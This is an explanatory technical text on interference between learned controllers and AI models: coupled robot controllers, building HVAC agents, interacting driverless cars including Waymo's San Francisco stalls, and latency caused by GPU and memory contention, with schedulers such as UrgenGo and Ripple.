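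### What changes when the controllers are learned

The apps in all three smart-home studies followed fixed if-then rules. Learned controllers add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on what else was running while they trained.

In the room from the earlier example, a learned controller might set the heater's output from the outdoor temperature and the time of day. If it trained with no cooler in the room, it will supply too little heat once somebody installs one. If it trained beside a cooler that steadily removes 100 watts, it will have learned to supply an extra 100 watts. If somebody then replaces that cooler with one that stays off in winter, the extra heat will eventually make the room 4 °C too warm, even though nobody has changed the heater.

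*SEEC* (Jang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of effect in a simulated humanoid robot, where one learned controller moves the legs and another moves the arms. Walking shakes the robot's body, and the arm controller has to compensate to keep the hand steady, for example when carrying a plate of snacks. Jang and colleagues trained arm controllers in three ways, then replaced the walking controller with one the arm controllers had never encountered and measured how much the hand's average linear and rotational acceleration increased.

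| How the arm controller trained | Increase, straight line | Increase, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| With one finished walking controller | Failed | Failed |
| Together with a walking controller that was also learning | 57% | 60% |
| With randomly generated shaking and no walking controller | 34% | 22% |

The arm controller that had trained with one finished walker failed in all four walking tasks, because it moved the arms too violently.

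The arm controller in the last row had not adapted to any particular walker, so its increases of 34 and 22 percent suggest that the new walker shakes the body more. The arm controller in the middle row had considerably larger increases, and the difference roughly measures how much it had come to depend on the old walker.

The controller trained with random shaking also kept the hand steadier than the jointly trained controller when both used the walker from the joint training. But Jang and colleagues gave the first controller another advantage by rewarding it for matching the forces that a physics formula recommended, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from the varied shaking. Each result is based on three runs per task.

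Jang and colleagues assumed that the arms are too light to disturb the legs noticeably. That may hold for a finished arm controller, but the assumption is less reliable during training. *JAEGER* (2025), on another humanoid controller, reports that training the upper and lower body at the same time was unstable. The upper-body controller had not yet settled, so its movements disrupted the lower body's training and worsened its balance. The developers had first trained the legs with the upper-body joints held still, which was much easier but did not expose the leg controller to arm movements.

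Some researchers replace the separate controllers with a single one. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) argues that separate controllers for a legged robot's body and arm can only adapt passively to the disturbances they cause each other, and trains one controller for both. This removes the interaction between separate controllers, but developers can no longer replace the arm controller and keep the walking controller.

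A controller that keeps learning after installation can change its neighbour's conditions even if nobody replaces a component. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a small machine in which one learned controller tilts a board to steer a marble through a maze and another balances a pendulum mounted on the same board. Neither has access to the other's state, reward or training. The marble controller keeps learning on the real machine, while the pendulum controller learned entirely in simulation and stays fixed. As the marble controller changes how it tilts the board, the disturbances that reach the pendulum can change.

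Learned controllers can also cause problems by all acting the same way at once. In the office that Kasnesis and colleagues simulated, the five zones on each floor share a fan and a cooling coil, so one zone's demand affects its neighbours. A controller that measures only its own zone cannot directly distinguish warming caused by that zone's heat load from warming caused by the other zones. If all the zones request cooling at once, the building's power demand peaks, and many electricity tariffs include an extra charge for the highest peak of the month.

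Kasnesis and colleagues trained a group of 15 controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward penalized high demand and new monthly peaks. In five simulated test years, the building's highest demand still averaged 106 kilowatts, compared with 91 to 97 under three sets of fixed rules. The peak fell to 97 when they trained a new group that also received readings from each floor's power meter.

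The researchers conclude that live information about the load lets independent controllers spread their demand. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first group of controllers already received data on the whole building's demand, and the researchers trained each group only once.

Kasnesis and colleagues' tests of their own design give clearer evidence about why the controllers peak together. Each of the design's 15 controllers learns a model of its zone and uses less power when a signal shows that the other two floors are busy. The tests used the same simulated year in which the controllers had learned. Without the signal, the peak was 92.9 kilowatts. With the signal but identical settings, all the controllers on a floor reacted together, and the peak was still 92.3 kilowatts. It fell to 84.8 kilowatts only when each controller also adjusted for itself how much weight to give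 to saving energy, so that some used less power while others kept cooling.

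## Autonomous vehicles that react to one another

A heater and a cooler affect each other through the temperature of the room, but neither tries to predict what the other will do. A driverless car does make such predictions, and repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Its sensors measure where the nearby road users are and how fast they are moving.
2. A prediction model estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds.
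3. A planner chooses a path that avoids those positions.
4. The car moves a short way along the path.

When two driverless cars meet, each measures and predicts the movement of a car whose behaviour depends partly on its own. If one slows down, the other predicts that it will stop, plans to go first and speeds up. The first car then has to predict and plan again.

### Mutual prediction

Suppose two driverless cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, at the same speed and from the same distance. Each car's prediction model predicts that the other car will keep doing what it is doing now, and its planner sends it across if the other car seems to be waiting.

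| Moment | What both cars are doing | What each predicts the other will do | What each plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving | Cross | Brake |
| 2 | Braking | Wait | Move off |
| 3 | Moving | Cross | Brake |

If two driverless cars keep hesitating in the same way, neither crosses. If people were driving, one of them would react a little sooner or flash the headlights. Small differences in distance and sensor noise would usually lead one driverless car to go first too, so an endless standoff is unlikely. But both cars could plausibly hesitate for a few seconds, and at higher speeds both may go at once.

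*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle but collides with a second automated car that has the same start and destination as the scripted one. Scripted vehicles follow a fixed path or a very simple rule, so a test that uses them leaves out most of the ways another automated car would react to the car being tested.

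The prediction model's training data can make this worse. A model trained mainly on recordings of human drivers learns how people respond. Suppose people let a merging car into a certain kind of gap 70 percent of the time. A well-trained model will forecast a 70 percent chance of being let in, and a planner that requires at least 60 percent will start to merge. If the cars in the next lane run a planner that never gives way in such a gap, the forecast will still be 70 percent and the car will still start to merge, but those cars will never let it in.

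The assumption that nearby drivers respond as people do belongs to D in the formula D, S ⊨ R, and the software in neighbouring cars has made it false. Retraining on recordings of automated cars would help until another company changed its planner. The humanoid robot's arm controller failed similarly when it was trained with one walking controller and then used with another.

It's unclear how often this happens on real roads. The simulated collision shows that the vehicles' reactions to each other matter, but it doesn't show that training on human drivers caused it.

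### The same software in every car

Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas people make different mistakes at different times. Failures can therefore cluster in those conditions even if the total number of failures stays the same.

Suppose 20 cars are in one neighbourhood, and each is stuck 1 percent of the time. On average, 0.2 cars are stuck. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance that five or more are stuck at the same moment is less than two in a million. If instead a single condition stops all 20 at once, 1 percent of the time, the average is still 0.2. A test that measures only how often a car gets stuck gives the same result for both fleets.

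Real fleets fall somewhere between the two, because cars with the same software still arrive at a junction at different moments and see it from different angles. A large advantage of identical software is that one update can correct the mistake in every car.

A driverless car's position in a line also matters. *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (KQED, 2026) quotes Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, as saying that if the first car in a long line cannot determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". The cars behind may be stuck without having made a mistake themselves.

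### How a small slowdown grows along a line

Cars in a line can also cause problems when none of them misinterprets its surroundings, because each may respond slightly too strongly to the speed of the car in front. String stability means that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car.

A simple model of car-following shows how a controller can work well behind one car and badly in a line. Suppose each car sets its acceleration by the difference in speed between itself and the car ahead, after a delay of τ seconds:

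acceleration now = k × (speed of car ahead − own speed), measured τ seconds ago

The constant k determines how strongly the car responds. If the car in front changes to a new steady speed, the follower will settle at that speed as long as

kτ < π/2, or about 1.57

But if the leader's speed keeps swinging up and down at a frequency ω, in radians per second, the size of the follower's swing divided by the leader's is

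√( k² / (k² + ω² − 2kω sin(ωτ)) )

This exceeds 1, which means that the swing grows, whenever 2k sin(ωτ) is greater than ω. For slow swings sin(ωτ) is almost equal to ωτ, so some swings will grow unless

kτ ≤ 1/2

Herman, Montroll and colleagues worked out both limits in *Traffic Dynamics* (1959). Between 0.5 and 1.57, a follower passes a test in which it has to settle behind one car, but a long line of such followers amplifies disturbances. With a delay of one second and k = 0.614, for example, a swing that repeats about every eight seconds grows by 10 percent at each car. After ten cars it has grown by a factor of

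1.1¹⁰ = 2.59

The table shows how a 5 km/h swing in the leader's speed passes from car to car, and compares it with a swing that shrinks by 10 percent at each car.

| Cars behind the leader | Swing grows 10% per car | Swing shrinks 10% per car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 km/h | 5.0 km/h |
| 1 | 5.5 km/h | 4.5 km/h |
| 5 | 8.1 km/h | 3.0 km/h |
| 10 | 13.0 km/h | 1.7 km/h |
| 20 | 33.6 km/h | 0.6 km/h |

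If traffic averages 30 km/h, the twentieth car can't slow by 33.6 km/h, so it stops. The drivers behind it are then in a jam caused by something barely noticeable twenty cars ahead. Lines of human drivers also form jams this way.

Some of the first widely sold systems for automatic car-following also amplified disturbances. These systems, called adaptive cruise control, keep a car at a set speed or at a distance from the car ahead. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021) measured seven car models from the 2018 model year, from two makers. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable, meaning that a disturbance can grow as it passes back along a line of cars. They then drove a line of identical cars of one model. A disturbance of 6 mph (10 km/h) at the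 front grew to 25 mph (40 km/h), and the cruise control in the last car switched itself off. If each car amplified the disturbance by 10 percent, it would take 15 cars to grow that much.

These results describe cars that are eight years old and don't establish how current systems behave. Learned controllers can also be designed to have the opposite effect. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project put 100 cars with speed controllers trained by reinforcement learning into rush-hour traffic near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Camera recordings suggested that people driving close behind these cars used less fuel, though the researchers calculated fuel use from the cars' movements rather than measuring it. A learned controller's effect on traffic depends on what its developers reward. If training rewards only a car's own comfort and spacing, nothing in it discourages a slowdown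 that will force the twentieth car behind to stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case of driverless cars getting in one another's way involves the people who help them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running a large fleet of robotaxis (driverless taxis) in the city.

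Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. This created a backlog for remote staff, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo named the number of requests as the main reason for the stoppages (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

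In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) counts 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, draws on the records of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble with them. |
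| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or bring them back. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day. |

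More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED gives 62 as the number of cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve. (Both KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, turn the 1,593 stops into more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is almost twice as many as were there.)

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is economical if the cars need help rarely and at different times. It's hard to judge how much spare capacity this leaves, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often its assistants intervene (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

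A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 20. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait five minutes for its answer. If the rate then falls to 18 a minute, which the assistants could normally handle easily, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear.

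Waiting cars also take up road space. A car stopped at a junction for five minutes holds up other traffic, and the disruption may lead more cars to request help. The law professor Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures from the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the assistants deal with each car separately. Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

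Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

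### One car or many

Some of the trouble on the day of the power cut would have happened even with a single autonomous car. The car at the substation was blocking the way at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, so overloaded staff probably did not cause that blockage. Waymo also notes that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by congestion, other drivers and routine causes such as a crowded merge.

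The slow answers did depend on many cars asking for help at once. A single Waymo at a dark junction on an ordinary evening would have sent its request, received a prompt answer and driven on. The design assumes that a person is free to answer, but requests from other cars made that assumption false during the outage. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event did not look like a software failure in the cars themselves, and called it an "operational management failure".

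The effect on the city is less certain. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before, and a quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one car. But the agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Its count is probably too low, because staff were busy with the emergency.

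Waymo has since changed its cars and monitoring so that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert and the company can inform the whole fleet of a regional outage. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This reduces the number of requests in a power cut, which is probably more effective than hiring enough people for the worst evening of the year. It doesn't address other events that might make hundreds of cars need help at once.

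### Empty batteries on the Fourth of July

Seven months later, on 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in and around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some sat idle so long that they had to be towed.

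Waymo confirmed that some cars had run out of charge but by mid-July had not said how many, according to Barmann (2026) in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) repeats the company's explanation that the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic.

Unlike a remote assistant, a battery serves only one car, but the time that car needs to get back to a charger depends on the road it shares with others. A driverless car uses electricity for its computers and sensors even when it isn't moving. For example, a car that has 10 kilowatt-hours left and uses 2.5 kilowatts while standing can wait for four hours, which is plenty on a normal night. If it's stuck for longer, its battery runs out and it blocks the lane, so the cars behind it have to wait longer and use more of their own charge.

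It isn't known how much the robotaxis affected one another on 4 July. The dead batteries alone don't show that they did, because any electric car will run out of charge if human drivers keep it in a jam for long enough. The stronger evidence is a long line of stalled Waymos that blocked Edie Road, a key connection in the Presidio. But it isn't known which of those cars stopped first, or whether it stopped because of its battery, its software or the traffic.

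Other causes certainly contributed. The bridge was closed, and far more people drove in than the city had expected. Uber told city officials that a few blocked roads can affect a whole network, and pointed to Waymo's cars, but Uber is a competitor. Traffic was also bad in general. By 9 pm, according to Uber's own figures, 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

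Remote assistance may have been a problem again. Many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once, but he was speaking generally, and Waymo's statement blamed only "extreme traffic congestion". According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor's letter to the state also cites reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers did not work as designed. That would be a fault in a single car's equipment, even if it mattered most when many cars were stuck.

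### Lines and standoffs

The evidence for two incidents in November 2026 is much weaker. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind one van in San Francisco. The van had "apparently" parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. Herger's blog post includes no explanation from Waymo, so the cause should be treated as a guess.

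If the guess is right, the first car was only obeying the road markings and would have waited even if it had been the only robotaxi in the city. The long queue, however, required several cars. All 23 cars would wait if they had the same rule, whereas among 23 human drivers, somebody would probably have crossed the markings and others would have followed.

The other incident involved two companies. In Austin, a Waymo reportedly turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab, another driverless taxi, while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs by the Cybercab's passenger. The wrong turn, if it happened as the passenger describes, was one car's error. The Cybercab might have backed out of the way if the road behind it had been empty,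 but the second Waymo had stopped there, as any car would behind a stopped one. Each company could have instructed its own cars to move, but neither could direct all three.

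## Models that share processors and memory

During the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis all over the city waited for the same few remote assistants. The models inside a single car or robot also wait for things they share, though usually for only a few thousandths of a second. They tend to run on one computer, where they use the same memory and often the same graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Contention is the slowing of components that use the same limited resource at the same time. It can lead to a wrong movement in four steps:

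1. One model starts to use the memory or the GPU heavily.
2. Another component's requests have to queue.
3. That component's result comes late.
4. The machine acts on an old view of the world.

The late result may be wrong only because of its age. Suppose a detector correctly finds a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in a camera image, but takes 0.1 seconds longer than usual. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car moves

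15 m/s × 0.1 s = 1.5 m

in that time, so the pedestrian is only 18.5 metres away when the extra delay ends.

A deadline miss occurs when a result arrives after the machine needs it. Developers who time a model on an otherwise idle computer will not see the misses that occur when another model is using the same processors and memory. In the formula D, S ⊨ R, D includes the assumption that the computer will produce results as quickly as it did in the test, which is false when the other model slows it down.

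The problem matters more now that robots run language models as well as small detectors. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists contention for memory and interference between tasks on shared processors among eight barriers to running large models on robots.

### Waiting for memory

A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't fit inside the processor, so the processor has to fetch them repeatedly from memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, limits how fast it can do this. In the DGX Spark, a small computer that NVIDIA sells for running AI models, the GPU and CPU share a nominal bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

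In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran a language model with eight billion weights on this computer. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, the model reads about 15.2 GB and takes 69 to 74 milliseconds. That is 205 to 220 GB/s, at least three quarters of the computer's nominal memory bandwidth. A robot's routine tasks move far less data. Mapping obstacles or estimating distances from two cameras moves at most 1.6 GB each time.

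The routine tasks nevertheless slowed down the most. Zhang and Ma ran four of them on the CPU while the language model generated text on the GPU, and the tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the same language model did not slow them at all. The four tasks are ordinary software, so in this experiment a machine-learned component slowed down components that do not use machine learning.

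Further measurements show where the time went. Fetching one item from memory took the CPU 126 nanoseconds on average when the GPU was quiet and 284 when the GPU was reading heavily, which is 2.25 times as long. Suppose a task normally takes 40 milliseconds and spends half of that waiting for memory. Beside the busy GPU it will take

20 + 20 × 2.25 = 65 ms

and miss a deadline of 60 milliseconds, even though its own calculations are as fast as before.

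The slowdown in this test came from main memory taking longer to return data. A calculation that needed nothing from memory kept its full speed, and the share of the CPU's cache look-ups that failed hardly changed. The cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. If another program had been pushing data out of the cache, more look-ups would have failed, and the slowed program would have had to fetch that data from main memory.

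Zhang and Ma think the GPU gets most of the bandwidth because it can have thousands of requests waiting at once, while the CPU has only a few. In one test, a CPU program that could read 30 GB/s alone got only 6.6 GB/s beside the language model. The total traffic was still about 50 GB/s below the memory's peak, so adding up the two demands would not have predicted the slowdown.

In *EDGEPACE*, Mei, Pei and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of memory traffic from that of calculation. They processed images from four cameras on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots. A GPU program that calculated a lot but used little memory had almost no effect on the camera task. When they replaced it with a program that read and wrote memory constantly, the camera task missed 73 percent of its deadlines.

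They also tried to predict the misses from total memory traffic. An alarm set at 28 GB/s caught only 45 percent of them, and 94 percent of the alarms were false. A meter that averages traffic over 20 milliseconds can hide a short burst long enough to delay a camera image. Measuring how often the camera programs were stuck waiting for memory worked much better, catching 84 percent of the misses with 9 percent false alarms.

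*DeepPicar* (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy car, built for about $70, that steered with the same neural network design as a full-sized NVIDIA test car. When the network had the car's small computer to itself, reading the camera, running the network and setting the wheels took 22.9 milliseconds on average and never more than 23.7 in 1,000 images. But when other programs competed for memory, the network took up to 11.6 times as long, even though it still had one of the computer's four processor cores to itself.

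Bechtel and colleagues found that reserving part of the cache for the network did not help, but limiting the other programs' memory traffic did. Reserving cache may have failed because the network is too large. Its roughly 250,000 weights take up about a megabyte at four bytes each, and the whole cache holds half a megabyte, so the network would have had to keep fetching weights from main memory however much of the cache it had.

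### Waiting for the graphics processor

Models can also delay each other on a shared GPU. A program sends work to the GPU as a series of kernels, each one step of the calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The GPU splits each kernel into blocks and spreads these over its processing units. A model's kernels normally wait in a queue called a stream, and programmers can give some streams higher priority than others.

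Giving a model priority on a shared processor provides only limited protection from delays. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, ran two detectors from a driving system on one GPU. The 2D detector, which finds objects in camera images, had higher priority than the 3D detector, which finds objects in laser-scanner data. Sharing the GPU still raised the 2D detector's 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95 percent of its runs finish, by 30 percent.

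One reason is that the GPU does not interrupt a block that has already started, so an urgent kernel may have to wait for a less urgent one. The detectors also compete for cache and memory bandwidth, which stream priority does not control. The GPU in this experiment had only six priority levels, so a system with more than six models has to give some of them the same priority.

*KerColle* (Li, Giannoula and Vijaykumar, 2026) describes a similar problem inside a single robot model, of the kind that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A large vision-language part first interprets the scene, and then a smaller part called the action head computes the movements. To save time, a robot can run the action head for one image while the vision-language part processes the next.

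When the two phases overlapped, the action head produced movements at about half the rate it reached alone, while the vision-language part hardly slowed down. The action head's kernels are tiny, often lasting a few millionths of a second, but they queue behind very large ones. In one example, the GPU needs three rounds to work through a vision-language kernel's 768 blocks, and the action head's 128 blocks can't start until the third.

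The GPU had spare computing power. In the four models that Li and colleagues measured, its processing units typically worked at 18 to 30 percent of their peak rate. The large kernel occupied the places where blocks can run but left much of the arithmetic hardware behind them idle. Li and colleagues propose a GPU that admits at least one block from each waiting kernel and then gives priority to kernels that need the idle hardware. In simulation, this design raised the number of movements the models produced by 20.5 percent on average, but it would require changes to the chip.

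### How late is too late for a car

A car's reaction time includes more than the running time of its models. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, split it into three parts:

reaction time = wait for the next sensor reading + running time of the models + time spent in queues

A camera that takes 30 images a second may take up to 33 milliseconds to record a new danger. Contention then increases running times, which can lengthen the queues.

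Queues are especially harmful when a component receives results faster than it can use them. Suppose new positions of the surrounding cars arrive every 40 milliseconds, but the planner takes 100 milliseconds to process each set and works through them in order. Each set is then 60 milliseconds older than the previous one was when the planner starts on it. After one second, the planner is starting on positions that are 0.6 seconds old, and a car driving at 15 metres per second moves nine metres in that time. Liu and colleagues describe a mismatch like this in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Its designers avoid it by combining the sensor results only ten times a second, which makes the system slower to react to objects that only the cameras can detect.

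Liu and colleagues tested how much delay a car can tolerate by holding back its commands in a simulator for longer and longer until it crashed.

| Situation | Car's speed | Distance | Delay at which the car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | 20 km/h | 10 m | 622 ms |
| The car in front brakes | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411 ms |
| Another road user cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
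| A hidden road user cuts in | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

The driving software they tested took 74 milliseconds to respond on average, well within all four limits. But its slowest response took 203 milliseconds, long enough for a crash in the last situation, so the average is a poor measure of safety. Responses were also slower in dense traffic because the models had more to process, and dense traffic is where a car is most likely to need a quick response.

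Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested the effect of delay on whole journeys. Their simulated car used a network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They ran each of four versions of the network 12 times at each delay. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the versions completed 92 to 100 percent of their routes. The completion rate began to fall at 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds it was 0 to 8 percent, and at least 83 percent of runs had collisions.

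Longer braking distances probably don't explain such a sudden collapse. The distance a car needs to stop is

v² / (2a) + vL

where v is its speed, a its braking deceleration and L the delay. At 15 metres per second and a firm 7.5 metres per second squared, the first term is 15 metres, and a delay of 200 milliseconds adds only three.

A more likely cause is that late corrections make the car swing from side to side. In the simple model of car-following, a follower settles at a new speed only if kτ, the strength of its response multiplied by its delay, is below about 1.57. If k is 10, the follower settles with a delay of 0.1 seconds (kτ = 1.0) or 0.15 seconds (kτ = 1.5), but with a delay of 0.2 seconds (kτ = 2.0) its speed swings more and more widely. A steering network is far more complicated than this model, but it may have a similar threshold. Weng and Yun also note that a longer delay reduces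 a controller's margin of stability.

The experiment doesn't isolate delay completely, because the time between commands also increased to match delays of 100 milliseconds or more. The car with a 200-millisecond delay received only five new commands a second, compared with 20 in the fastest setting, which may explain part of the collapse.

A machine can sometimes save time by using a faster but less accurate model. Weng and Yun's network can also work with images at 75 percent of the normal width and height, which take less time to process. With the smaller images, the car stayed in its lane almost as well but ran more red lights, presumably because traffic lights are small in the image. When the car used full resolution only near traffic lights, it ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 when it always used the smaller images. The car got the positions of the lights from the simulator, though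 a real car could get them from a map.

### Robots that act while they calculate

Robots face even longer delays. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, due to appear at a conference in April 2027) tested four models that control robot arms. An arm doing delicate work needs a new command about every 33 milliseconds. The models took 117 to 396 milliseconds to run on a powerful desktop GPU, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a computer that a robot can carry.

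Each model produces a batch of commands at once because calculating takes longer than carrying out a single command. Suppose a batch has 16 commands, which last about 530 milliseconds, and calculating the next batch takes 300 milliseconds. The robot can finish the batch and stand still while it calculates, or it can take its next picture 300 milliseconds before the batch ends and calculate while it moves. The second option keeps the motion continuous, but the next batch is then based on where the arm and the objects were about nine commands earlier.

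Jung and colleagues define staleness as the time between taking a picture and carrying out an action based on it:

staleness = time of action − time of picture

In 43,200 simulated task attempts, a robot's calculating and moving overlapped by different amounts. More overlap made the robot up to 3.9 times as fast but lowered its success rate by as much as 56 percentage points. The size of this drop depended on the model. No single setting was best for speed, success and energy use together.

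The delay in this study came from the models' own slowness rather than from another model sharing the hardware. An old picture misleads the robot equally whatever caused the delay. Competition from another model would add to delays that are already several times longer than the interval between commands.

### Giving the GPU to the most urgent task

Engineers could avoid many missed deadlines by reserving enough time for the slowest run of every model, but this wastes a lot of capacity. In *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) measured LaneNet, a lane-finding network whose slowest run took about 340 milliseconds, although 95 percent of runs took less than 160. Reserving 340 milliseconds for every run would leave the processor idle for more than half of that time in most runs.

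A scheduler, a program that decides which work goes next, can respond to what is happening instead. UrgenGo, the scheduler that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates how urgent each task chain is. A task chain is a series of steps from a sensor reading to a result, such as detecting objects in a camera image and then following them from one image to the next. Its urgency is

urgency = 1 / (time left until the deadline − work still to do)

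The work still to do is the estimated time for the remaining steps on the CPU and the GPU. The difference in the brackets is the chain's spare time, so a chain with little spare time has high urgency.

The first two rows below use average running times that Zhu and colleagues measured, with a deadline of 120 milliseconds. In the last two rows, the calibration chain has waited 40 milliseconds and the navigation chain has completed 30 milliseconds of its work.

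| Moment and chain | Time left | Work left | Spare time | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, calibration | 120 ms | 57.3 ms | 62.7 ms | 0.016 |
| Start, navigation | 120 ms | 41.0 ms | 79.0 ms | 0.013 |
| 40 ms later, calibration | 80 ms | 57.3 ms | 22.7 ms | 0.044 |
| 40 ms later, navigation | 80 ms | 11.0 ms | 69.0 ms | 0.014 |

The waiting chain has become about three times as urgent as the other. A fixed priority would not have changed.

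UrgenGo uses these values as follows:

1. Before the system goes into use, it runs each chain alone and records how long every kernel takes.
2. While the system is running, it intercepts the models' requests to the GPU. It does this with a substitute for a standard NVIDIA software library, so it needs no access to the models' source code.
3. It ranks the chains by urgency and gives the more urgent ones a higher priority on the CPU.
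4. It reserves the GPU's highest-priority stream for tasks whose urgency is exceptionally high, and spreads the rest over the other streams.
5. While an exceptionally urgent kernel is active, it holds back the others and checks every millisecond whether they can continue.
6. If a chain can no longer meet its deadline, it drops the chain's remaining tasks to free the processors for others.

Zhu and colleagues tested UrgenGo with data from a self-driving bus. At slightly below the normal load, the chains missed 3.8 percent of their deadlines. This rate was 61 percent lower than with PAAM, an earlier fixed-priority scheduler, which implies that the chains missed nearly 10 percent with PAAM. At the normal load, they missed 6.4 percent with UrgenGo, 54 percent lower than with PAAM. Most of these tests replayed recorded sensor data, so late results could not affect the bus's driving, and the tests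 did not measure safety.

The formula also leaves out how much a late result matters, so a scheduler of this kind depends on engineers to set suitable deadlines. At the start of the test, the scheduler ranked the calibration chain, which checks that the cameras and laser scanners are aligned, as the most urgent. Zhu and colleagues give calibration as an example of a task that can tolerate longer delays, but in the test it had the same deadline as most of the other chains.

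### Turning spare time into a memory budget

UrgenGo controls the order of work on the GPU but does not limit the memory traffic that work causes. Ripple, the scheduler that Zhang and Ma built for the DGX Spark, does limit this traffic, even though the computer has no meter for it and no direct way to restrict it.

Zhang and Ma get around this by using what they know about the language model and the CPU tasks. The model's layers always run in the same order, and the size of a layer's weights determines how much data the GPU must read, although it is unclear how long the reading will take. For the CPU tasks, they know the deadlines and finishing times but not exactly how much memory traffic the tasks cause.

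Ripple predicts when a CPU task will finish with a simple equation:

finishing time = a + κC

Here, a is the time the task takes without GPU traffic, C is the amount of data that the GPU reads or writes in the meantime, and κ is the delay that each gigabyte causes. After every run, Ripple compares the prediction with the actual time and adjusts a and κ. It then calculates how much GPU traffic the next run can tolerate:

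allowance = (deadline − a) / κ

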